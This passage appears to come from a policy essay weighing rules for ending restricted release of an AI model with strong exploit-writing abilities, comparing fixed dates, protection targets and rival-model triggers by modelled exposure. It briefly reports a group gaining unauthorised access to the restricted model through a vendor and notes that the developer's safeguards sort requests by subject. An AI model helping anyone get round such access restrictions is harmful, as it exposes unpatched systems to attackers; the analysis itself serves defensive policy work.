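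The 90% target can't be reached while the restriction is in place. The partners can protect only 80% of the systems, and the organisations that run the other 20% can't begin until the restriction ends. A developer that chose 90% because it seemed safer than 80% would leave 200 systems exposed indefinitely.

The fixed date looks better if the rival arrives on day 300. The partners have finished by day 160, so a release on day 180 exposes only the outside organisations, for a total of 4,000 system-days. Waiting for the rival leads to the same total, starting on day 300, but makes everyone who wanted the model for other purposes wait another 120 days.

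If the rival's model were open-weight, the outside organisations could start using it on day 120 too. The developer's choice would then matter much less to those with the skill and equipment to run the rival's model.

### What someone would have to measure

Ending the restriction on a fixed date requires no measurement at the time, and everyone can plan for it. Organisations that have put off their repairs know how long they have left, and a developer with a commercial reason to keep its model exclusive can't easily extend the restriction. But attackers can plan for an announced date too, and someone has to choose it beforehand by estimating how fast defenders and attackers will move. Landolt and colleagues' estimate of 168 days is the most careful attempt so far, and it relies on success rates that are rough estimates generated by a language model.

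Setting a target share of protected systems requires a list of the systems that matter and a way to tell which of them are safe. Counting patches isn't enough, since users may not have installed them. The number of flaws is also uncertain. Claims Journal reports that Anthropic's total of 129,000 came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that the company thought the true figure was at least five times higher. The share can also fall while defenders work hard, because each newly discovered flaw makes more systems count as unprotected.

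Someone independent would need to measure progress toward the target. A security company with early access to the model has an advantage over its competitors until the target is met, so it would have a reason to report slow progress.

To apply the rival rule, someone has to test other models soon after they appear and decide how similar a model must be to count as a rival. GLM-5.3 was a rival to Mythos Preview in exploit writing by early September, but perhaps not in long attacks. Testers also can't check a model that a foreign intelligence agency keeps to itself.

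Theft complicates the rule further. At least one group gained access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors within about five weeks of the April announcement, according to Just Security. If access by one group is enough to end the restriction, the restriction should have ended before most partners had repaired much. If it isn't, the developer needs to estimate how many attackers have access, which attackers won't disclose. In the example, noticing the rival 60 days late would delay the release from day 120 to day 180 and produce the same 20,000 system-days as the fixed date.

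The developer also has to say what it will release when a rival model appears. By October anyone could download GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's public models still blocked most security work, and its best restricted models were well ahead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have unlocked the abilities that GLM-5.3 had already made public and kept the newer ones restricted. But its safeguards aren't designed for that, because they mostly sort requests by subject rather than by how much skill the answer takes.

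Giving more defenders access before any public release avoids much of the conflict between the rules. If the developer in the example gives the outside organisations access on day 80, they finish on day 120, just as the attackers get their model. Only the partners' last 200 systems are then exposed, and the total falls to 4,000 system-days, half the total under the rival rule alone. The developer must be able to identify these organisations and trust them with the model, and some would need the money and engineers that Ee and Kraprayoon recommend.

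The developer could help defenders it can't identify by announcing a latest date for public release and promising to release an ability sooner if independent testers find it in a model that attackers can get. It would still have to make an exception if attackers could use the model to cause damage that nobody knows how to prevent, since no amount of extra time is certain to produce a defence.
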